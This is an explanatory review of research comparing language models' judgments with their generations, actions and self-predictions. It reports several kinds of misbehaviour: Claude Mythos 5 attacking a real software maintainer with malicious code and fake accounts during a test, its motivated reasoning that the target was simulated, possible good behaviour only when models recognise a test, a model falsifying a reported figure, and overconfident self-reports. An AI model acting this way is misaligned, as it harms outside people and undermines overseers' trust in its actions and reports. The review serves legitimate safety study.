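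Sun and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to detect whether a solution's reasoning was valid. For GPT-oss-20B, an open model, the probe was 89% accurate on new solutions that the model had graded correctly. On flawed solutions that the model had approved, its accuracy fell below 50%. This drop alone is weak evidence about the model's internal activity. The training examples included only correct grades, so the model had approved every valid solution and no invalid ones, and the probe could have learned to predict the grade instead of validity. A second probe provides stronger evidence, because it was also trained on wrongly approved solutions and still couldn't reliably detect their flaws. The model's internal activity apparently contained no signal of these flaws, or at least none that a simple classifier could detect.

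In the last experiment, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had approved and changed the final answer to a wrong one, for example from 20 to 21. The models then changed their verdict in 51% to 87% of cases. When the researchers left the text alone and instead substituted the internal activity produced by the wrong answer, 52% to 86% of verdicts changed.

The final answer influences the verdict, as it should. A solution that ends in 21 contains an additional error, so a careful judge who had missed the original flaw, or thought it harmless, would still reject it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the right answer led the models to excuse a flaw they would otherwise have penalised. A better test would use a wrong answer that follows from the flawed steps and check whether the judges object to the flaw itself.

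Sun and colleagues suggest that the bias could come from training that rewards models only for correct final answers, but they did not test this. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* provides some evidence for it. Training three small models to solve problems changed their accuracy at judging another model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, while training them to judge solutions raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. However, the models only had to say whether a solution was correct, not find its flaws.

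### Barely reading the candidate answer

*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) removed differences in background knowledge by giving two models a passage that contained everything they needed. The models answered questions about the passage and then judged their own answers. They were more accurate at answering than at judging on three of four reading tests. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

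Because approving everything would match the generation score, a lower judging score means that a model rejected more right answers than wrong ones. This can happen even if the model is fairly good at telling them apart. Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones:

| | 90 of 100 answers are right | 50 of 100 answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 4.5 | 2.5 |
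| Wrong answers caught | 4 | 20 |
| Judging accuracy | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Generation accuracy | 90% | 50% |

The same judge looks slightly worse than the generator on easy questions and much better on hard ones. The models probably made more mistakes on MuSiQue, so this effect alone could explain why that dataset was the exception.

Bandyopadhyay's own explanation relies on *attention*, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier parts of a text when processing later ones. When judging, the models attended to the passage three to five times less than when answering, and hardly attended to the candidate answer. This suggests that they judged the answer without properly comparing it with the passage.

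But attention weights are indirect evidence. A candidate answer may be only two words long, so it will receive a small share of attention even if the model uses it fully. A more direct test is to swap a right answer for a wrong one and see whether the verdict changes. It usually did in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so those judges were certainly using the final answer. A single cause can't explain both mathematics graders that rely too much on the answer and judges on reading tasks that almost ignore it.

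Further training on generation made Bandyopadhyay's models approve too many answers, and further training on evaluation made them worse at generating answers. The second result conflicts with *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, where training on evaluation improved generation. The studies used different tasks and training methods, so neither result is likely to hold for models in general.

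### When the verdict doesn't match the internal judgment

A model might also assess an answer correctly but fail to express its assessment. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* by changing how the model had to reply. They asked small open models whether an answer was correct, then either asked whether it was incorrect or told the models to reply "No" if it was correct.

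For each prompt, they recorded the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents the text so far, just before it gave its verdict. The difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers gives a direction, *w*, along which the two tend to separate. This direction worked poorly when the instructions changed. The researchers therefore compared the hidden states for the same answer under different instructions and found a small set of directions, *E*, that mostly reflected how the model had to reply. Removing these left what they call the isolated judgment:

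isolated direction = (I − EEᵀ) w

The table shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. None of these four instructions were used to find *E*.

| Instruction | Model's verdict | Isolated judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer incorrect? | 0.665 | 0.802 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.787 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.809 |

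A confusing instruction therefore damaged the verdict much more than the underlying assessment. When Jang and colleagues changed the hidden state along *w*, the verdict shifted accordingly for every model and dataset under the ordinary question. This test matters because a classifier trained on labelled answers can find information that the model never uses. The same concern applies to *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which obtained good evaluations from the internal activity of small models that generated poor text.

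With ordinary instructions, the verdict seems to do almost as well as the original direction *w*. The published averages imply that the verdict scored about 0.79, compared with 0.815 for *w*. Poor expression can explain why a judge fails when "No" means correct, but it explains few of the mistakes these models make when simply asked whether an answer is correct.

The loss may be greater in *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* tests whether a model detects an error separately from whether it can state a verdict. In two of its tests, all eleven models internally distinguished correct from corrupted solutions on every problem. But when the models had to answer YES or NO, the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 could hardly tell the solutions apart. Five minutes of training on 1,000 examples of YES and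 NO verdicts gave Llama a clear ability to do so. Such brief training is more likely to have taught it how to reply than how to follow competition mathematics. However, the internal signal may not show that the models recognize errors, since a corrupted step can also stand out merely as improbable text.

### A test that left the answer in view

*Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* follows an earlier test from which the same researchers drew a much more negative conclusion. They wanted to know whether a model could train itself by judging its own reasoning, which would require it to recognise valid solutions to problems it can't solve. They *pre-registered* the test, fixing the criteria for success before running it. As *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* describes, they used 51 AIME problems from 2018 to 2023 that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, had failed in all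 1,024 attempts.

The model failed every criterion. Seventeen further measurements, on models with up to 72 billion parameters, at first seemed to confirm the result. The researchers then noticed that their corrupted solutions still ended with the right answer. A model that relied on the final answer couldn't have distinguished the correct versions from the corrupted ones, so the test couldn't show whether the models used the steps at all. The researchers found the internal signal only after correcting this. Pre-registration had prevented them from changing the criteria afterwards, but it couldn't reveal a flaw in the materials.

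Sun and colleagues kept the right answers in their flawed solutions to test whether models check the steps when the answer gives no reason for doubt. The design is sound for that question. But if they had used only flawed solutions with wrong answers, they would have found that the models judged solutions about as well as they solved problems.

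## Do models act on what they judge correctly?

Many models now work as *agents*, which choose an action such as running a program or sending a message, see the result, and choose again. The item is then a situation instead of a question. For the judgment task, researchers describe the situation and ask the model what is true in it or what would be right to do. For the generation task, they put the model in the situation and have it act. They send the two prompts separately, so the verdict can't influence the action.

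### A hospital's waiting times

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used this design with 248 situations in which someone could gain by breaking a moral norm. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter 38, enter 29, or ask for an extension. As an observer, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When the prompt began "You are Dana", it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

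In 19% of the situations that qualified for the comparison, OLMo-3 usually took the action it had judged wrong. The rate was 58% when a system prompt ordered the wrong action. In versions of the same situations without the incentive, the rate was 10%, so about half of the gap between judgment and action appeared even without an incentive.

The probabilities that the model gave to the wrong option allow a more precise comparison:

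gap = P(wrong option when acting) − P(wrong option when judging)

The gap in probability was 0.18 with the incentive (0.44 − 0.26) and 0.12 without it (0.28 − 0.16). The incentive added about 0.05, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.09. The corresponding interval for the model's usual choices runs from 0 to 19 percentage points, so the evidence that the incentive matters comes mainly from the probabilities.

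The 19% also refers to a selected group. Of the 208 situations in the four main categories, the model's judgments were unstable in 74, it hardly ever chose the wrong option in 38, and it both endorsed and chose the wrong option in 22. Only the other 74 qualified. If the 19% rate holds for them, OLMo-3 acted against its stable judgment in about 14 of the 208 situations, or 7%. The 19% can't be used to calculate a conditional difference, because it leaves out situations in which the model endorsed the wrong option but acted properly.

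Unstable judgments could produce a gap by chance. OLMo-3's verdict switched between acceptable and wrong options in 20% of situations when the wording changed. But when Reblitz-Richardson kept only situations in which four wordings led to the same verdict, the part of the gap due to the incentive grew from 0.05 to 0.08. It would have shrunk if noise in the judgments had produced it.

### The effect of training and reasoning

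Whether a model showed the gap depended on its *post-training*, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the gap. Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 made from the same Llama weights, did not, and neither did Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B when it answered without reasoning. These three could still have a gap too small to detect. OLMo-3, also from Ai2, did show the gap, so the developer alone doesn't explain the difference. Its gap was already present after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example replies.

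Models had to give reasons before their verdict in the judgment prompt, but could answer only with a single letter in the action prompt. This difference probably explains much of the gap between judgment and action that remained without an incentive. OLMo-3 and Llama chose the wrong option less often when they could reason about the stakes before acting than when they first did an unrelated task of similar length.

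But reasoning may have made the models follow rules more than their own moral judgment. In a separate set of situations, obeying a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying the rule instead of protecting that person. In Llama, the effect shrank to about a seventh of its usual size, and reasoning mostly led the model to contact the person who could give approval.

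### Is the gap a contradiction?

A model can reply differently to two different prompts without contradicting itself. Reblitz-Richardson's prompts contained the same facts in the same order and were nearly equal in length, and the observer also knew that Dana's job was at risk, so missing information can't explain the difference in replies. The comparison with the twins controls for the change of perspective and the missing reasoning, provided their effects are the same with and without an incentive.

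Role-playing is harder to rule out. The model could treat "You are Dana" as a request to continue a story about a worried clerk. If it enters 29 because a person in Dana's position might, its choice is a prediction about a character, which is compatible with the verdict that she should enter 38. Comparing the twins can't rule this out, because removing the incentive also removes the character's motive. The distinction matters for whether training should improve the model's judgment or change how it treats the role, though it may not matter to someone who relies on an agent, since the agent enters the false figure either way.

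### Right facts, wrong action

Questions about facts avoid the problem of character, because whether a door is locked doesn't depend on who is asking. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, took 19,663 moments from agents' work in simulated households, text games, customer service, web browsing and programming. At each moment, they asked a system to pick the next action from a list and, separately, to answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying.

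Seventeen of the eighteen systems choose from the options without writing any reasoning. Many are *System One models*, built to make such choices quickly and cheaply. The eighteenth, GPT-6.1 Sol, reasons before choosing. The table shows four systems, with conditional differences calculated from the published rates.

| System | All facts right | Correct action if all facts right | Correct action otherwise | Conditional difference (points) | Share of wrong actions with all facts right |
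|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 60% | 69.3% | 52.5% | +16.8 | 49% |
| JEV | 83% | 79.2% | 61.9% | +17.3 | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 82.8% | 67.8% | +15.0 | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 89.5% | 70.1% | +19.4 | 85% |

In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions followed correct answers to all the factual questions, and the share was higher in more accurate systems. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that stronger systems mainly stop misreading but still choose the wrong action after reading correctly.

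The last column is misleading on its own because it depends on how often a system reads situations correctly. GPT-6.1 read 94% of them correctly, so if its errors were unrelated to reading, 94% of its wrong actions would follow a correct reading. The actual figure is 85%. In every row of the table, wrong actions were less common after a correct reading than after an incorrect one. Stronger systems also chose better after reading correctly. JEV acted wrongly in 21% of those cases and GPT-6.1 in about 10%.

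Correct reading therefore predicts correct action only weakly. GPT-6.1's phi coefficient is about 0.14, partly because it rarely failed at either task. Even when these systems got a fact wrong, they chose a correct action more than half the time, presumably because many decisions don't depend on every fact.

### Why the facts were not enough

When a model answers factual questions correctly but then acts wrongly, the questions may have left out a fact the decision required. In such cases, the wrong action doesn't show a failure to use knowledge. For example, an agent fetching a mug may correctly answer that it is standing in the kitchen, that its hands are empty and that its last action succeeded. If it saw the mug in the drawer earlier, it should open the drawer, and if it saw the mug on the shelf, it should go there. Its three answers are the same in both cases, so they can't determine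 what it should do.

Li, Krishnan and Padman give a test for this. They group all situations *s* that share a goal, rules and the same correct factual answers, and let *G(s)* be the set of correct actions in each. The facts are sufficient only if at least one action is correct throughout the group:

⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅

They then generated situations that pass the test. Some models answered every factual question correctly and always chose the right action when the prompt contained only the facts. When the same models had to choose an action based on the agent's full history, their accuracy was 20 to 45 points lower. Giving them their own factual answers recovered 15 to 28 points, and a simple program that worked out the action from those answers was right 96% to 100% of the time.

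This is strong evidence that the models could extract the facts and could apply them, but often failed to do both in a single step. It applies less to models that reason in writing, which can note the facts before they decide.

In the ordinary situations, supplying the correct answers to the factual questions raised accuracy by at most 7 points for all but two systems. In the simulated households, telling JEV the next sub-goal, such as finding a mug before washing it, added 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. Much of the apparent failure to act on knowledge was therefore due to poor planning.

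The gap between judgment and action was clearer for rules. When the researchers changed a stated policy, systems read the change correctly but acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases. For example, an agent that can report a new refund policy when asked may still process refunds under the old one.

### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated a model's beliefs from its internal activity instead of asking for them. GPT-OSS-20B moved around a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Probes, the simple classifiers described in the previous section, estimated where the model took itself to be and whether it had the key. The researchers inferred how much the model valued each position from the moves it made. They then calculated what a move gave up:

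belief-action gap = highest expected value of any move − expected value of the chosen move

The gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the model's move, both calculated from the estimated beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

The drop agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's results, but part of it may come from the method. After the model reasoned, the probes found its exact location 13.1% of the time, down from 34.8%. When the estimated location is vague, the expected values of different moves tend to be closer together, so any move appears to give up less value relative to the best one. A measure that compares the chosen move with the best one in each possible position fell less, from 0.681 to 0.582.

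The inferred values are also unreliable. They predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. A large gap before reasoning might therefore mean that the researchers had misestimated what the model valued. The clearest cases, which don't depend on these estimates, are three examples in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. Okcu and colleagues chose these as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

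### What a probe knows about patients

Comparing a model's internal activity with its output can also exaggerate the gap between knowledge and behaviour. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient descriptions and messages, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%, while a probe trained on its internal activity reached an AUROC of 98.2%. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, although AUROC and the share of hazards flagged are different measures.

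The two percentages measure different things. *AUROC* is how often a hazard scores higher than a harmless case, and guessing gives 50%. The 45.1% is *sensitivity*, the share of hazards flagged at one threshold. Sensitivity depends on that threshold, and flagging every patient would raise it to 100%. A system could even have an AUROC of 100% and a sensitivity of zero if it scored every hazard above every harmless case but below the threshold.

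The model also left 84.4% of harmless cases unflagged. Treating its replies as a two-valued score gives an AUROC of 64.8%, the average of 45.1% and 84.4%, and makes the gap between the probe and the replies 33 points. A still better comparison would set the probe's threshold to leave the same share of harmless cases unflagged, then count the hazards it detected.

Even a fair comparison wouldn't show that the model knew about the hazards, because Basu and colleagues trained the probe on physicians' hazard labels, which the model never received. Physicians also wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished physicians' writing from patients' would achieve an AUROC of about 83%. Testing the probe within each half would show how much it had learned about medicine.

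Part of the gap may also come from how the model worded its warnings. A program searched the replies for words such as those for an emergency, so a warning in other words would count as a miss. Changing the model's internal activity in the direction that separated detected from missed hazards corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 detections into misses. This is better evidence than the AUROC that some of the information could influence the output, though most of the errors remained.

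### An attack on a real software project

During a test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

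Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the situation with simulated tools. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then gave the model this summary and either let it continue working or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

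With about four additions, Mythos 5 judged more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only made preparations. Across these versions of the summary, correctly judging the attack did not predict whether the model would attack. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the number of runs in which it continued to 3 of 25. Like the reasoning experiments with OLMo-3, this suggests that a stated rule can change a model's actions when recognising the harm does not.

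Unlike OLMo-3, Mythos 5 could reason at length in both roles, so a lack of time to think can't explain the difference. But the models were asked directly about harm when judging, whereas an agent in the middle of a long task had to think of it unprompted. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

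The model's judgment also changed during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues interrupted 25 runs after every turn to ask about the maintainer, and Mythos 5 increasingly replied that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. So even if the model judged correctly at the start, it may no longer have held that judgment when it attacked. Its actions might then have matched its current judgment, which would have become wrong in a way that suited the task.

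Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*. For example, Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such tools. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

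Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also noted that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. These conditions made the attack possible, but they don't explain why the model's actions differed from its answers.

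Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, and the newer models did so much more often. If the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test, their actions could match their stated judgments in tests but not in ordinary work.

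## Can a model's prediction of its own success be trusted?

A statement such as "I can probably fix this bug" is also a judgment, but it is about the model's own performance rather than a candidate answer. Users need such predictions to decide whether to give a model a task, and agents need them to decide whether to start, continue or ask for help.

Because item-level consistency is weak, a model that can tell good bug fixes from bad ones may still be unable to fix the bugs. But a prediction of its own success doesn't have to be inferred from its judging ability, because anyone can compare the prediction with the outcome. If a model has estimated an 80% chance of success on each of 500 similar tasks and completed 400 of them, the estimate is informative, even if the model is bad at judging other models' work and didn't arrive at the figure by introspection.

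The model's actual success must be compared with the prediction itself, not with whether the prediction was right. A model that always predicts success is right exactly when it succeeds, so the second comparison would make it look perfectly consistent, as it would a model that approves all its own answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the success rate. A calibrated model completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates the tasks that the model will complete from those it won't. AUROC, here the chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure, measures discrimination. The *Brier score* depends on both calibration and discrimination:

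Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25. In the table, three imaginary models each complete 70 of 100 tasks.

| What the model says | Average prediction | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70%" on every task | 70% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| "90%" on 60 tasks (it completes 54) and "40%" on the other 40 (it completes 16) | 70% | 0.79 | 0.15 |
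| "99%" on the 70 tasks it completes and "90%" on the 30 it fails | 96% | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The model that predicts 70% for every task is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't show which 30 tasks it will fail. The model that predicts either 99% or 90% is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score, yet a user who knew its record could avoid every failure by treating 90% as a warning. Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination. A user can convert overconfident predictions into realistic ones using past outcomes, but no conversion can separate successes from failures when every prediction is the same.

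### An optimistic start

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They had each model answer every training question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the target was two thirds. The model gave its prediction through an extra output added to the network rather than in words.

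The table shows results for two versions of the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. One was trained only on trivia questions, and the other on all four kinds of task.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, all four | Brier score, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
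| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

A model trained on trivia to predict its own success could also distinguish well between arithmetic questions it would get right and ones it would get wrong, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate. When the task was to supply the last word of a passage, its predictions were uniformly low and much worse than always predicting a 50% chance of success. Good predictions on one kind of task therefore don't guarantee calibration on another.

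These predictions concern success, which isn't the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, which would succeed about three quarters of the time by picking at random. The predictions might also reflect how hard a question is for models in general. To check this, they compared two similarly capable models with different training data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, but training a model on its own results had only a small effect.

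They also looked at a model trained on human preferences, as chatbots are. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were poorly calibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed them. With two options, the adjustment amounts to dividing the log-odds by 2.5:

adjusted log-odds = original log-odds / 2.5

This turns 99% into about 86% and leaves 50% unchanged. It preserves the order of the two-option predictions, so it improves calibration without changing discrimination.

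### Overconfident before and during the task

Studies of later chatbots and agents have mostly asked the models to state their chance of success as a percentage, with less encouraging results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python problems, then had them attempt the problems separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

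The models had to predict their success without reasoning first, since a model allowed to reason could have solved the problem before predicting. Barkan and colleagues therefore also tested ten models, some with reasoning, on 499 longer tasks that involved fixing bugs in existing software. After each command a model ran, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

Working on a task did not reliably improve the models' estimates of whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, which at first improved discrimination, the ability of their estimates to separate successes from failures. Their confidence on tasks they would fail then slowly caught up, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Only four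 of the ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after their first command. Models with reasoning did no better than those without.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, also found that agents do not reliably judge their success better after finishing a task than before starting it. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but completed 22% of their tasks. Estimates made before a task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though not always significantly. A model reviewing its work has more information, but it also tends to approve answers it has already given. Asking the model to look for bugs instead gave the best calibration.

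Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by predicting 50% every time.

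### What overconfidence costs

Barkan and colleagues also had models decide whether to accept paid programming contracts. A correct solution earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar, so the expected profit from a contract with success probability *p* is:

expected profit = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A model whose only goal is to maximise profit should accept a contract whenever *p* is above 50%. Each model received nine contracts in a row and was told the result of each one it accepted. Half the problems were solvable, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

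Claude Sonnet 3.5 initially accepted far too many contracts, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models continued to predict success rates above 50% after repeated failures, although they had been instructed to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence.

Sonnet's discrimination didn't improve. A model can earn more without better discrimination by applying a stricter standard, which drops the least promising contracts first. Suppose a model gains $1 for each accepted contract it solves and loses $1 for each one it fails. If it accepts 90 of 100 contracts and can solve 48 of those 90, it earns $6. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about and can solve 35 of them, it earns $20, although it ranks the contracts the same way in both cases.

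The experiment used only problems that all the original models had solved or all had failed. A model could have chosen well from a general sense of which problems are hard, so the experiment can't show that its choices reflected anything specific to its own abilities.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions, given their inflated estimates. The main evidence is that the models consistently accepted contracts above some level of stated confidence and declined those below it. But each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply, so it may have matched the decision to the number it had just written. This evidence is therefore weaker than that from the comparisons in the previous section, where researchers asked for a judgment and an action in separate prompts.

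### Learning to ask for help

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained six small open models to choose between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger model. Each model answered every question five times to determine which ones it could solve. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

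They tried two main kinds of training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learned to reproduce the right decision, either alone or after an explanation. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own explanation and decision, and received +1 if the decision was right and −1 if it was wrong. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. The decision score is the average of two F1 scores, one for each possible decision, and random decisions would score about 0.5 at best.

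| Training | Decision score | Problem-solving performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on decisions alone | 0.41 | 13% |
| Fine-tuning with the model's own explanations | 0.65 | 95% |
| Fine-tuning with a stronger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

Training a model to assess itself can change the ability it is supposed to assess, a problem that doesn't arise when it judges other models' answers. After fine-tuning on decisions alone, some models got worse at solving problems, but their decisions still matched their earlier abilities. Yang and colleagues therefore measured each model's abilities again after training. Reinforcement learning gave the best decisions in most comparisons and preserved problem-solving, though its decision scores on science were lower, between 0.57 and 0.69.

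A model can delegate at the right overall rate but still delegate the wrong questions. After fine-tuning with a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had always chosen to solve. These figures imply that it could solve 87% of the questions it kept and 58% of those it delegated. It therefore had some ability to tell which questions it could solve, but more than half of its delegations were unnecessary. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

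The label "solvable" is generous in mathematics, because a model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Choosing to solve such a question would often count as the right decision, even though a user who asked once would usually get a wrong answer.

A model could also make good decisions by recognising which set a question came from, without assessing the question itself. The three sets of mathematics questions ranged from school problems to competition problems. To test whether the models did this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each set. The real decisions scored 3.4 to 9.6 points higher than the shuffled ones, so the models did distinguish between questions from the same set. But most of their advantage over random decisions came from telling the sets apart.

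Another test used 722 programming problems. The decisions of two Qwen models correlated with their own success rates even after controlling for OLMoE's success rates, with partial correlations between 0.22 and 0.32. OLMoE is a model from another developer. The decisions' correlations with OLMoE's success rates, after controlling for the Qwen model's own, were below 0.1. The decisions therefore reflect more than what is hard for OLMoE, but they might still reflect what is hard for Qwen models in general.

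Even imperfect decisions about which questions to delegate were useful. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of the mathematics questions correctly. When it delegated some of them to a much larger model, accuracy rose to 80%, compared with 72% when the same number were chosen at random. Sending every question to the larger model gave 86%.

Training can also improve a model's stated probability of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent for giving confidence estimates that matched the outcome. The agent became better at predicting early on which tasks it would fail, and it completed no fewer tasks. It did not clearly become better at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Its estimates could help a user decide which tasks to pass to a stronger model, but not which attempt to keep.

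### Asking about effort instead of confidence

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) examines whether confidence is the right thing to ask models to rate. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks, then rated their confidence, effort, ability and understanding from 1 to 10. They also rated three aspects borrowed from research on human emotion, such as how pleasant the task was.

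Ratings of high effort and low ability usually predicted wrong answers at least as well as low confidence did. The emotional ratings added little. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average, depending on task difficulty and whether the models were open. Picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this gain, since a rating will sometimes come out best by luck. But effort was the best predictor so often that luck is unlikely to explain its advantage.

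Effort ratings predicted success best on tasks that required reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings worked better for recalling facts. This makes sense, because a model can retrieve a wrong date with as little effort as a right one.

The paper also describes effort as better calibrated than confidence, but this claim is harder to interpret. A confidence rating of 8 out of 10 can reasonably be read as an 80% chance of success, but an effort rating of 8 out of 10 has no obvious equivalent probability. Any claim about the calibration of effort therefore depends on how the researchers convert the ratings into probabilities.

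In a second experiment, models could decline to answer difficult questions after reflecting on their likely performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it got 35% of those it answered right after considering its confidence, 39% after considering effort, and 42% after considering confidence, effort and ability together. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding figures were all between 52% and 53%, because it declined almost none of the questions it would get wrong. Its ratings still helped predict which answers would be right, so part of the problem was that it didn't act on them.

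Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and reported effort still helped to predict failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for answer length and outside ratings of difficulty. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the effort ratings reflect something about the model and not only the question. They don't claim that models experience effort, and the ratings can be useful whether or not models do.

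### Words on the tip of the tongue

A model's self-report can also fail to reflect knowledge that the model shows on another test. Xia and colleagues asked models to name words from their definitions, and let them answer that a word was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it. Among the words that the models failed to name, the odds of a tip-of-the-tongue report were almost the same whether or not the model could recognise the word in a multiple-choice test (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.50).

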